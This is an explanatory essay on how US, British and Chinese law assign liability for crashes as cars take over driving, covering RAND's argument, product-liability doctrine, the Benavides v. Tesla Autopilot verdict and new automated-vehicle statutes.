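# The shift of crash liability from driver to manufacturer under automation

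## RAND's argument that liability follows control of the car

When a car crash injures someone in the United States, a driver usually pays, through an insurer, because most crashes appear to be a driver's mistake. If the car was steering, braking and navigating by itself, there may have been no human mistake, and the injured person may instead seek compensation from the company that built the car.

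James Anderson and five colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, developed this argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2014), a guide for policymakers. A 2016 edition covers the same material. They worried most that manufacturers who expect to pay for crashes might hold back cars that would crash less often.

People often conflate three claims: that drivers will be at fault less often, that manufacturers will be liable, and that manufacturers will end up bearing the cost. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

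### Negligence and defects

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Someone who sues a driver for it has to show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. RAND's example is a man too lazy to repair his brakes who then hits a pedestrian. An earlier study from the same institute, Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009), in *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, put numbers on the same man, using a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

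B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. With a 50 percent chance of a $10,000 injury, P × L comes to $5,000, so the man is negligent if the repair would have cost him less than that.

Insurance adjusters settle most crash claims by rules of thumb rather than a formula. For example, they presume that the driver behind is to blame for a rear-end collision. When RAND wrote, twelve states had no-fault insurance, under which crash victims claim on their own policies and can sue the other driver only if their injuries pass a severity threshold.

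Manufacturers answer under product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. The details vary by state, but many states follow parts of the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute that bind a court only where it adopts them. The 1998 Restatement recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a product's departure from its own intended design, such as brittle steel in a wheel or a cable cut on the assembly line. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was.
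- A design defect is a fault in the design itself. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is the cost-benefit test (lawyers also say "risk-utility"). The 1998 Restatement takes this second approach and requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.
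- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a product's risks.

So liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, while claims about design and warnings come close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

### Levels of automation

How much the driver matters to liability depends on how much of the driving the car was doing. RAND used a scale of automation from 0 to 4 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, published in 2013. In September 2016 the US transport department adopted a 0-to-5 scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. PAVE's explanatory handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the SAE levels as the industry's standard language.

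| NHTSA level (RAND's scale) | Nearest SAE level | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | 0 | Drives throughout |
| 1: single functions automated | 1 (but see below on emergency braking) | Drives, with help |
| 2: two or more functions working together | 2 | Watches the road, ready to act at once |
| 3: car drives itself in some conditions | 3 | May do other things, must take over on request |
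| 4: car needs no human driver | 4 and 5 | None while the system drives |

The important boundary for liability lies between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the car offers driver assistance, and a human must keep watching the road. From Level 3, it offers automated driving, which means the system performs the whole driving task while engaged.

NHTSA's scale put automatic emergency braking, which appears in one of RAND's main examples, at Level 1, but SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022), lists it at Level 0 on SAE's scale because a system that intervenes only momentarily doesn't change the driver's role.

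### The argument in premises

The argument runs through chapters 7 and 8 of the guide. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Cars take over the driving from people, by degrees.
2. A driver who properly relies on the automation is not at fault when it crashes.
3. People stop assuming that some driver is to blame for every crash.
4. Crash victims turn to the manufacturer.
5. Manufacturers see this coming and delay the technology or raise its price, so that fewer people get safer cars.

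RAND's central claim in its 2014 guide is that, as cars take over more of the driving, the change "may lead" to manufacturers answering for crashes that drivers answer for now. Kalra and colleagues had written almost the same sentence in 2009, but with "will lead" instead of "may lead". RAND did not hedge consistently in the 2014 guide. It wrote in the summary that manufacturers' liability "may increase", but concluded in chapter 7 that it "is expected to increase".

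RAND expected a driver's fault to shrink roughly in proportion to how much the technology appears to control the car. A lane-departure warning leaves the driver about as responsible as before. But RAND wrote that if a car on autopilot runs into the car ahead while the driver is using the autopilot properly, it "seems odd to argue that the driver was at fault".

The premise depends on the word "properly". A driver who is supposed to watch the road but doesn't is not relying on the system properly. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) cites a precedent from aviation. In 1949, after a plane on autopilot caused a collision, a court blamed the pilot, who still had a duty to keep a lookout. The premise is therefore weak at Level 2 and much stronger from Level 3 up.

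Much of the blame for crashes could shift from drivers to manufacturers. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal study that attributed 5,096 of 5,471 crashes (93 percent) primarily to driver factors and 130 primarily to vehicle problems.

RAND regarded blaming drivers for crashes as partly a convention. If manufacturers capped every car at 30 miles an hour, deaths would almost surely fall, yet hardly anyone blames them for not doing it. Conventions can change, and RAND noted that manufacturers resisted air bags partly because they expected blame for crashes to move from drivers to themselves.

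The evidence for the last premise is thinner. RAND interviewed 30 people from industry and government in 2013, and a trade-association executive said that carmakers "will not shut up about liability". Lawyers for carmakers said liability could impede deployment. The interviews show that people in the industry were worried, but not that anyone held back a car. One interviewee, from a navigation-system company, was setting aside a share of profits for lawsuits that had not yet been filed.

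RAND also gave a reason to doubt that manufacturers would bear the cost of crashes themselves. They could insure against the risk or add the cost to the price of the car, while buyers paid less for motor insurance, on which Americans spent roughly $157 billion in 2009. Buyers would then pay for crashes much as before, but through a different company. The total might well fall, too. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith expects the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. Marchant and Lindor fairly object that people undervalue products that reduce future risks, so a buyer may balk at the higher price even if cheaper insurance would make up for it.

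### From a blameless driver to a liable manufacturer

The weak step is the one from "the driver was not at fault" to "the manufacturer is liable". It does not follow.

If a Level 4 car misreads an odd scene at a junction and hits a cyclist, nobody in the car has done anything wrong, but the cyclist still has to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is unlikely, since every car of that model runs the same software. To prove a design defect, she has to pay experts to show that an alternative design was reasonable when the manufacturer sold the car and would have avoided this crash. She probably can't bring a warning claim either. John Villasenor pointed out in Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014) that an injured driver of another car would not generally have a basis for one, and the same seems true of a cyclist. If she can't prove a defect, no one is liable, and what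 she recovers depends on her own insurance.

RAND recognized part of the problem. In such crashes, the guide notes, "there may not be an at-fault driver for the victim to sue", and suits against manufacturers cost more and take longer than ordinary crash claims. RAND also observed that the vast majority of crashes do relatively minor harm. A suit over a bent fender or a sprained wrist could therefore easily cost more than it would bring in. In *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Anderson, Brown and Safford trace the problem to an assumption underlying the whole US system, that crashes result from human driver error.

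Marchant and Lindor's case for manufacturer liability rests on a prediction about trials rather than a point of doctrine. An automated driving system is so complex, they argue, that after a crash the plaintiff's expert will almost always find some adjustment that would have prevented it. The jury then weighs the small cost of that adjustment against a death or serious injury. In Hand's formula, B is the cost of that one adjustment, and hindsight pushes P, the probability of the accident, close to 1. Before the crash, however, the manufacturer faced an almost endless list of possible adjustments, each guarding against something improbable. In principle, courts judge a design by what the manufacturer knew or could have known when it sold the car, but Marchant and Lindor doubt that this will happen in practice. They also expect more plaintiffs per crash. Today an injured driver mostly sues the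 maker of his or her own car, for protecting its occupants badly. After a crash in which an automated car appears to have malfunctioned, everyone hurt is likely to sue that car's manufacturer.

Legislators could make manufacturers liable by statute. Public Citizen's *Manufacturers’ liability for crashes in automated vehicles* presents one such scheme, "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", which would make manufacturers strictly responsible for crashes. Its proposers think that negligence and defect law will deter and compensate poorly once automated cars dominate the roads. RAND conceded in a footnote that the law could instead hold a car's operator strictly liable for its crashes, whoever was at fault. Courts can also divide responsibility for one harm by percentage, under comparative fault, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between a driver and Tesla.

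### Braking that works 80 percent of the time

RAND illustrated the incentive problem with two numerical examples. In one, an automatic braking system prevents a type of crash 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, it fails and the crash happens as it would have without the system.

If the system prevents 80 of 100 such crashes, the victim in each of the remaining 20 may sue the manufacturer as well as the driver. Without the system, drivers would answer for all 100, and the manufacturer would face almost no lawsuits. Installing it makes the public safer but exposes the manufacturer to as many as 20 lawsuits. RAND rightly argues that a manufacturer that looked only at its own expected liability might leave the system out.

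RAND's use of the term "manufacturing defect" is less convincing. RAND thought the 20 victims had a plausible claim of this kind because the product "did not work as designed", but that looks wrong under its own definition. If the engineers designed a system whose sensors detect four out of five hazards, and every car does that, then missing the fifth is part of the design. Two pages earlier, RAND said it did not expect much litigation over manufacturing defects. Villasenor's Brookings paper gives an example that does fit the term, in which a manufacturer accidentally ships one car with a prototype of its braking software, containing a flaw that the market version doesn't have.

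Treating a car's failure to stop as a manufacturing defect, on the grounds that its intended design was to stop before hitting things, would make nearly every failure of a safety device a manufacturing defect and leave little for design claims to cover. A plaintiff would have a better claim that a reasonable alternative design would have caught the hazard, or that the seller let buyers expect more than the system could do. RAND warned that such unrealistic expectations could produce substantial liability where courts still use the consumer-expectation test.

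The size of the threat to manufacturers depends on the liability standard. If they were strictly liable for every crash the system failed to prevent, few would want to sell it. The threat is smaller if victims have to prove that a better design was available, because some of the 20 will lose their cases.

The example is also odd because the manufacturer joins the driver as a defendant instead of replacing the driver. Emergency braking cuts in when the driver has failed to brake. In the 20 crashes that still happen, the driver was driving the whole time and was probably negligent.

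### Selling 70 percent when 90 was feasible

The other example is harder. A crash-prevention system works 70 percent of the time, and the manufacturer could have raised that to 90 percent with more time and work. If someone is hurt in a crash that the better version would have prevented, is the design defective?

Out of 100 crashes, 30 still happen with the system as sold, and 10 would happen with the better one. Assuming that the better version prevents everything the worse one does, 20 of the 30 crashes were avoidable in this sense. What a court makes of that depends on its baseline:

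- Against a car with no system at all, the product prevented 70 crashes. It is hard to call that defective.
- Against the 90 percent version, the product let through 20 crashes that it need not have. The question is then whether the extra work would have cost less than the harm those 20 did.

Extra work also takes time, and RAND asked, but did not answer, whether the manufacturer may count the lives lost during the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 such crashes a year, the better version takes one more year to build, and the 70 percent version would never improve. Waiting allows 70 preventable crashes in the first year. After that, the better version prevents 20 more crashes a year than the 70 percent version would, so it must be in use for three and a half years to make up for the delay. A manufacturer would have a far better defense if it were allowed to show a jury this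 comparison.

Both ways of counting have drawbacks. If courts credit the manufacturer with all 70 prevented crashes, it may escape liability even if it rejects a much safer system that costs only slightly more. If courts look only at the 20 crashes it failed to prevent, the manufacturer may not sell any system until it can prevent 90.

RAND's guiding principle was that the technology should be allowed once it is better than average human drivers, and it wanted courts to compare automated cars with conventional ones. Marchant and Lindor expected courts to make a narrower comparison, between slightly different versions of the same automated system. The 1998 Restatement seems to support their reading. Its test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and evidence that the car drives better than a human doesn't show whether another design would have been safer.

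In the precedents RAND cites, safety comparisons have mostly not helped manufacturers. When General Motors defended pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks in the 1990s, it argued that the trucks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles on the road, but this largely failed to persuade juries. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, courts have generally excluded data comparing their risks with those of snowmobiles or motorcycles. But where plaintiffs brought up accident statistics first, judges let the manufacturer respond with its own, and that seems to have helped. In one such case the plaintiffs won and appealed anyway, presumably because they thought the comparison had reduced their award.

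### What RAND would have governments do

The guide describes six ways to ease the pressure on manufacturers, two of which cut liability directly. Congress could limit liability by statute, as it did for nuclear power in 1957 and for childhood vaccines in 1986. Or it could have NHTSA write detailed performance standards that preempt, or displace, state law, including injury claims. RAND doubted that a statutory limit was politically feasible or easy to draft. The technology was changing too fast for detailed standards, which one official compared to an elephant sitting on a mouse that is trying to run a race. Manufacturers also can't count on preemption where Congress has not spelled it out. The Supreme Court found preemption by five votes to four in a 2000 case about air bags, then rejected it eight to nothing in a 2011 case about seat belts.

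Two more options would change who pays. Federal reinsurance, modeled on the 2002 program for terrorism risk, would cover some of insurers' losses if insurance for automated cars became hard to buy. No-fault insurance would have people's own insurers pay after a crash, regardless of whether the driver or the manufacturer was responsible. In the states that tried it, no-fault insurance cost more than its supporters had hoped.

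An irrebuttable presumption that the driver is in control would prevent liability from shifting to the manufacturer. Every car would have a legal driver, who would be liable for a crash even if the car was driving itself. This would keep the existing insurance system intact, but it would also mean blaming people for crashes they could not have prevented, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's own remark about the properly used autopilot.

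RAND preferred the mildest option, in which courts keep using cost-benefit tests and count the crashes automation prevents. Beyond that, it wrote, "it is not clear that liability concerns justify any intervention at this point". It reasoned that injury suits compensate people and reward safe design, and that the risk looked insurable. RAND also described a catch-22 in which only courts can resolve the uncertainty, and only after someone has sold the cars and been sued. Five years earlier, Kalra and colleagues had viewed preemption more favorably, provided it came with a comprehensive federal regime.

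### Will existing law cope?

Webb (2017) observed that some scholars trust injury law to adapt, while others expect all liability to fall on manufacturers and stunt the industry.

Marchant and Lindor are close to the second group. They thought liability might block the technology in its early years, and were more willing than RAND to consider statutory protection or preemption. They argued that introducing imperfect automated cars soon may be better than waiting, but acknowledged that a protected manufacturer has less reason to make small improvements. They doubted that having buyers waive their right to sue would work well, because courts often refuse to enforce such waivers and a waiver could not bind the people in the other car.

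Villasenor reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his Brookings paper, he argued that courts have adapted product liability to a series of new technologies since the middle of the twentieth century and can do so again as cases arise. He opposed preemption by Congress, with a few narrow exceptions, such as protecting carmakers from liability when someone else converts an ordinary car to drive itself. As evidence that courts can adapt, he cited electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010 without raising legal questions that courts couldn't handle.

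That example proves little about a shift in liability, because a driver with stability control is still driving. Cruise control is a somewhat closer test. Marchant and Lindor count dozens of suits over it, many of them successful, yet carmakers kept installing it. Childhood vaccines are the strongest example for the other side, since Congress stepped in because it feared that lawsuits would drive many suppliers out of business.

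The two papers also address partly different questions. Villasenor's history shows that courts can work out who should pay. Marchant's question is whether manufacturers will sell the cars in the meantime, and he was no less concerned about that in 2020. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) examined what juries were likely to do and concluded that manufacturers were right to worry.

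## Crashes in cars that still need an attentive driver

Driver assistance is the hard case for RAND's argument. The car steers and brakes, often for hours without a mistake, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains legally responsible for the driving. People are bad at this kind of supervision. As the system becomes more reliable, drivers have less to do and find it easier to look away, but they must still react within seconds when it fails on rare occasions.

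RAND predicted that, in the resulting lawsuits, injured people would claim the manufacturer had misled drivers about what the system could do, and that manufacturers would insist the driver had been responsible all along. A federal jury in Miami heard both arguments in 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. According to Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. That overrode the automatic speed control but left some of Autopilot running, and the two sides still disagree about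 how much.

Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked.

McGee never denied his own part in the crash. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour. He knew it was his job to react to stop signs, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

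Tesla had reason to know that McGee was misusing Autopilot. The system locked out drivers who ignored its warnings to pay attention, and McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one chime away from another.

### Three theories of defect

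Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. They argued that the design was defective in three ways:

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual said to use its steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, and the car's GPS could tell one kind of road from another.
- Autopilot did too little to make drivers pay attention. It checked for hands on the wheel but did not use a camera to watch the driver.
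- The car did not warn McGee or brake, although it had detected the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Bloom let that claim go to the jury, partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

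Tesla objected that it had never designed the car to brake in these circumstances. This is a poor answer to a claim of design defect, because the plaintiffs' expert was criticizing that design choice. It might have been a good answer to a claim of manufacturing defect.

Florida law also helped the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) held that they could prove a design defect from consumers' expectations alone, without showing a reasonable alternative design. RAND had thought inflated expectations would be most dangerous for manufacturers under such a test. Tesla had run a commercial saying the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had credited the cars with "superhuman sensors". But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims.

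### The numbers in the verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Insurance Journal gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing by 0.33 recovers the full losses that the jury had in mind:

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
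| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The other 67 percent of the compensation, about $86 million, was McGee's share. He had already settled for an undisclosed sum, and the judgment does not require Tesla to cover any shortfall.

More than four-fifths of the $243 million Tesla owes is punitive damages, which the jury's division of fault did not reduce. The total is therefore a misleading measure of how far liability had moved, since the jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defense side, attributes the size of the punitive award to evidence about Tesla's marketing. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

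### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending as of its latest update on July 9, 2026.

Tesla's best argument, made in its post-trial motion, is that automatic braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that no car then on sale would have stopped for the Tahoe with the driver's foot on the accelerator (Tesla, 2025). A system that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for hazards that weren't there. If failing to stop made the Model S defective, every other car with driver assistance was defective too. This is a serious objection because Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made.

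It is less persuasive against the other two theories. Tesla counted only one car in 2019 that restricted driver assistance by location and four that monitored the driver with a camera. The plaintiffs' expert counted at least two manufacturers that restricted driver assistance by location. Even if such safeguards were rare, Tesla knew how to build at least one of them, since Autopilot already would not engage with a door open or a seat belt unfastened. Before 2019, federal crash investigators urged Tesla and five other carmakers to limit these systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better.

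The plaintiffs' case is weakest on causation. Their expert thought that McGee would have paid more attention if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, but conceded that he could have dropped his phone and crashed anyway. Tesla says that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, with his hands on the wheel, for at least 20 seconds. But McGee had 23 strikeouts, so he had clearly got used to relying on the car to drive. Bloom left the question to the jury, which seems right, though another jury could easily have decided the other way.

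In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if such verdicts stand. This is the same as RAND's last premise, but here it comes from business groups that want the verdict reversed. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment.

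The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, points to *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot, noting evidence that the system met industry standards. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the court applies that to the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award would stand. If it counts only Tesla's $42.6 million share, the cap is about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total bill to roughly $170 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensation, which would bring the total down to about $85 million.

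RAND had doubted that a law limiting liability was politically feasible. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

### Other Autopilot cases

*Benavides* is an unusual case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial, the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the jury cleared Tesla. The driver in that crash had been drinking. The outcomes may differ partly because of who was suing. A driver who sues has to explain his own conduct to the jury, but Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

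Most cases never get a verdict. Tesla settled on the eve of trial with the family of a driver named Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. In June 2026 came a settlement over a pedestrian's death in Arizona, which Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, reported. (Full Self-Driving is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system.)

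In September, Tesla settled another case, over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The same article describes *Benavides* as the one exception to Tesla's practice of settling fatal cases shortly before trial. That overlooks the trial Tesla won, but it suggests that no second large verdict had followed by then.

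When Tesla settles, it pays without a court finding a defect, so the payment doesn't establish that it was liable. The terms are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it pays a third of the loss, all of it or a token amount. Tesla also has good reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, which makes the few verdicts a poor sample of all cases.

Plaintiffs still blame drivers. After a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators have since found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

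### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

RAND's argument depends on people no longer assuming that a driver is to blame for every crash. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested a similar assumption in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. Participants read short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian, then rated how much the human and the machine were each to blame and how much each had caused the death. In most of the stories, either the human or the machine drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made an error. The main analyses of the three studies covered 786, 382 and 586 people.

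When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed whichever it was, and it made no significant difference whether that was the human or the machine. The results changed when both made mistakes, because the driver headed for the pedestrian and the supervisor failed to intervene. These are the average ratings from the second study, with the human figures worked out from the published regression:

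| Who drives | Who supervises | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nobody | 75.6 | – |
| Machine | Human | 59.5 | about 70 |
| Human | Machine | 48.5 | about 73 |

The middle row is closest to Autopilot. The machine received 16 points less blame when a human supervised it, although it had made the same mistake. The first study found a similar drop when a human rather than a second machine shared control. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the drop. The third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, found no such effect.

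These were brief invented stories, with no lawyers and no evidence about marketing, and the ratings are not percentages of fault. Still, the ratings suggest that RAND's premise about blame fails where a human supervises and is much better supported where the car drives alone. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers of shared-control cars, and suggested that federal rules might be needed instead.

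In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She compared the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. McGee fits this description only partly, because he was speeding and not watching the road.

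In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its human operator was watching a television show. Marchant and Bazzi recount that the car's sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives, while the operator faced possible criminal charges.

Marchant and Bazzi expected juries to be harsh on manufacturers, especially by awarding punitive damages more often and in larger amounts. They were writing mainly about fully automated cars, but two things they thought would anger jurors, exaggerated safety claims and corporate secrecy, also came up in *Benavides*. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had dwelt on Musk's statements and on a supposed cover-up of crash data.

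The Miami verdict matched both predictions. The jury blamed the driver twice as much as the manufacturer, as the experiments would suggest, and then punished the manufacturer severely. At Level 2, then, drivers remain at fault, and a manufacturer can be liable alongside them. How much the manufacturer pays depends less on its share of the fault than on punitive damages and private settlements.

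## Laws for cars that drive themselves

Once a car drives itself, there may be no inattentive driver for a jury to blame, and legislators in several countries have started deciding in advance who answers instead. The word "liability" runs four questions together here:

- Who answers for a traffic offence, such as running a red light?
- Who compensates the victim first?
- Who bears the final cost, once insurers and companies have finished claiming against one another?
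- Who must buy the insurance?

A law can settle one of these questions and leave the others open. RAND's prediction is mainly about who bears the final cost, the question legislators have done the least to settle.

| | Traffic offence | Pays the victim first | Final cost | Must insure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (partly in force) | Not the person in the driving seat; the company behind the system faces sanctions | The car's insurer | Whoever was legally responsible, if the insurer pursues them | The car's owner or user |
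| China (draft) | Manufacturer or importer | Compulsory insurance, up to a limit | Largely unsettled | Owner or manager |
| Germany | A careless human driver, if there is one | The car's keeper, through an insurer | The keeper's insurer, unless it can prove a defect | Keeper |
| Texas | Owner of the automated driving system | No special rule | Ordinary negligence and product liability | The car must have cover |
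| California | Manufacturer receives a notice | No special rule | Ordinary negligence and product liability | Manufacturer, for $5 million |

### Britain: immunity for the person in the seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, for a person who is in a position to control an authorised automated vehicle but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. This holds even if the consequences come after the person takes back control, provided they then drive as a careful and competent driver would.

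The immunity covers the driving but not the condition of the person in the seat, so someone too drunk to drive gets no help from it. Section 48 adds four exceptions:

- The car has demanded that the user take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out. The user keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with being ignored, which the rules require it to do.
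- The user gets out and leaves the car somewhere it may not stop.
- The car enters a road without payment of a toll or charge.
- The user has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to.

In court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not expired. This proof will usually depend on the car's own data.

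Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this company must keep the car fit to drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The company must be of good financial standing, and the government can suspend the authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The company answers to a regulator, which can also fine it for breaking the scheme's requirements, rather than being ticketed for traffic offences as a driver would be. The safety standard is that of careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than RAND's standard of the average driver.

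An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains that when a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer or a software supplier.

A cyclist hit by a Level 4 car is much better off under this approach than under US law, because she doesn't have to prove a defect. If anyone has to, it is the insurer, which can afford experts and will see many similar crashes. But the insurer may decide that suing the manufacturer over a broken wrist isn't worth the expense, in which case motor premiums cover the cost and the manufacturer pays nothing.

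Much of the British scheme has yet to take effect. The 2018 Act is in force, but by February 2026 the government had not published the list of vehicles it applies to. The part of the 2024 Act that governs authorisation was not in force in June 2026, and Simmons & Simmons expected most of the Act's working provisions, including the user's immunity, to take effect in the second half of 2027. Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services have been legally available since May 15, 2026, according to the firm's *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The offence of tampering with vehicles has covered self-driving software since January 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

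From January 7, 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. A name like "Full Self-Driving" would seem to break this rule. "Autopilot" is not on the list of protected words, but using it might still fall under a separate offence of misleading users about what a car can do. The British rules would let the authorities act before a crash, whereas the *Benavides* jury had to judge Tesla's marketing after two people had been hit.

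### China: the manufacturer answers for violations

In August 2026, China's legislature began considering a revised traffic law with a chapter on automated cars. Under Article 97 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a traffic violation that happens while automated driving is engaged. A company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with its system would have to prove it. Britain instead puts the burden of proof on the person in the seat. China's approach is more sensible because the company has the data.

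Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, told 刘 (2026) in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* that liability rules built around a driver's mistakes need adjusting when the system is driving. Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules, which would cover most of the market for now. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that Level 2 systems had reached 70.5 percent of passenger cars (presumably new ones), while the first Level 3 cars had only begun running in designated areas.

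The draft handles compensation for injuries separately from responsibility for violations, under its general rules on crashes in Article 91. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit. If a car has hit a cyclist who did nothing wrong, the "motor vehicle party" owes the rest, but no more than 10 percent if that party was not at fault. The chapter on automated cars does not define the motor vehicle party when software is driving. An owner asleep in the back could plausibly argue that he was not at fault, and the manufacturer could argue that it was not a party to the crash at all. Article 93 keeps manufacturers liable for defective vehicles, but the cyclist would still have to prove a defect.

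Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone in *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* that they do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. They also do not settle who is liable during a handover between the system and a person. Zheng worried that a carmaker could deactivate its system, or tamper with it after an accident, to avoid liability. Requiring the manufacturer to prove its case is much less useful if the manufacturer also controls the evidence. The draft gives police access to the car's data, but Zheng wants clearer rules on how long companies must store it and how they must protect it from alteration.

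The draft also extends compulsory insurance to automated cars but leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the general rule, owners or managers buy the insurance, and premiums vary with violations and crashes. Unless the State Council decides otherwise, an owner might therefore pay a higher premium because the manufacturer's software ran a red light.

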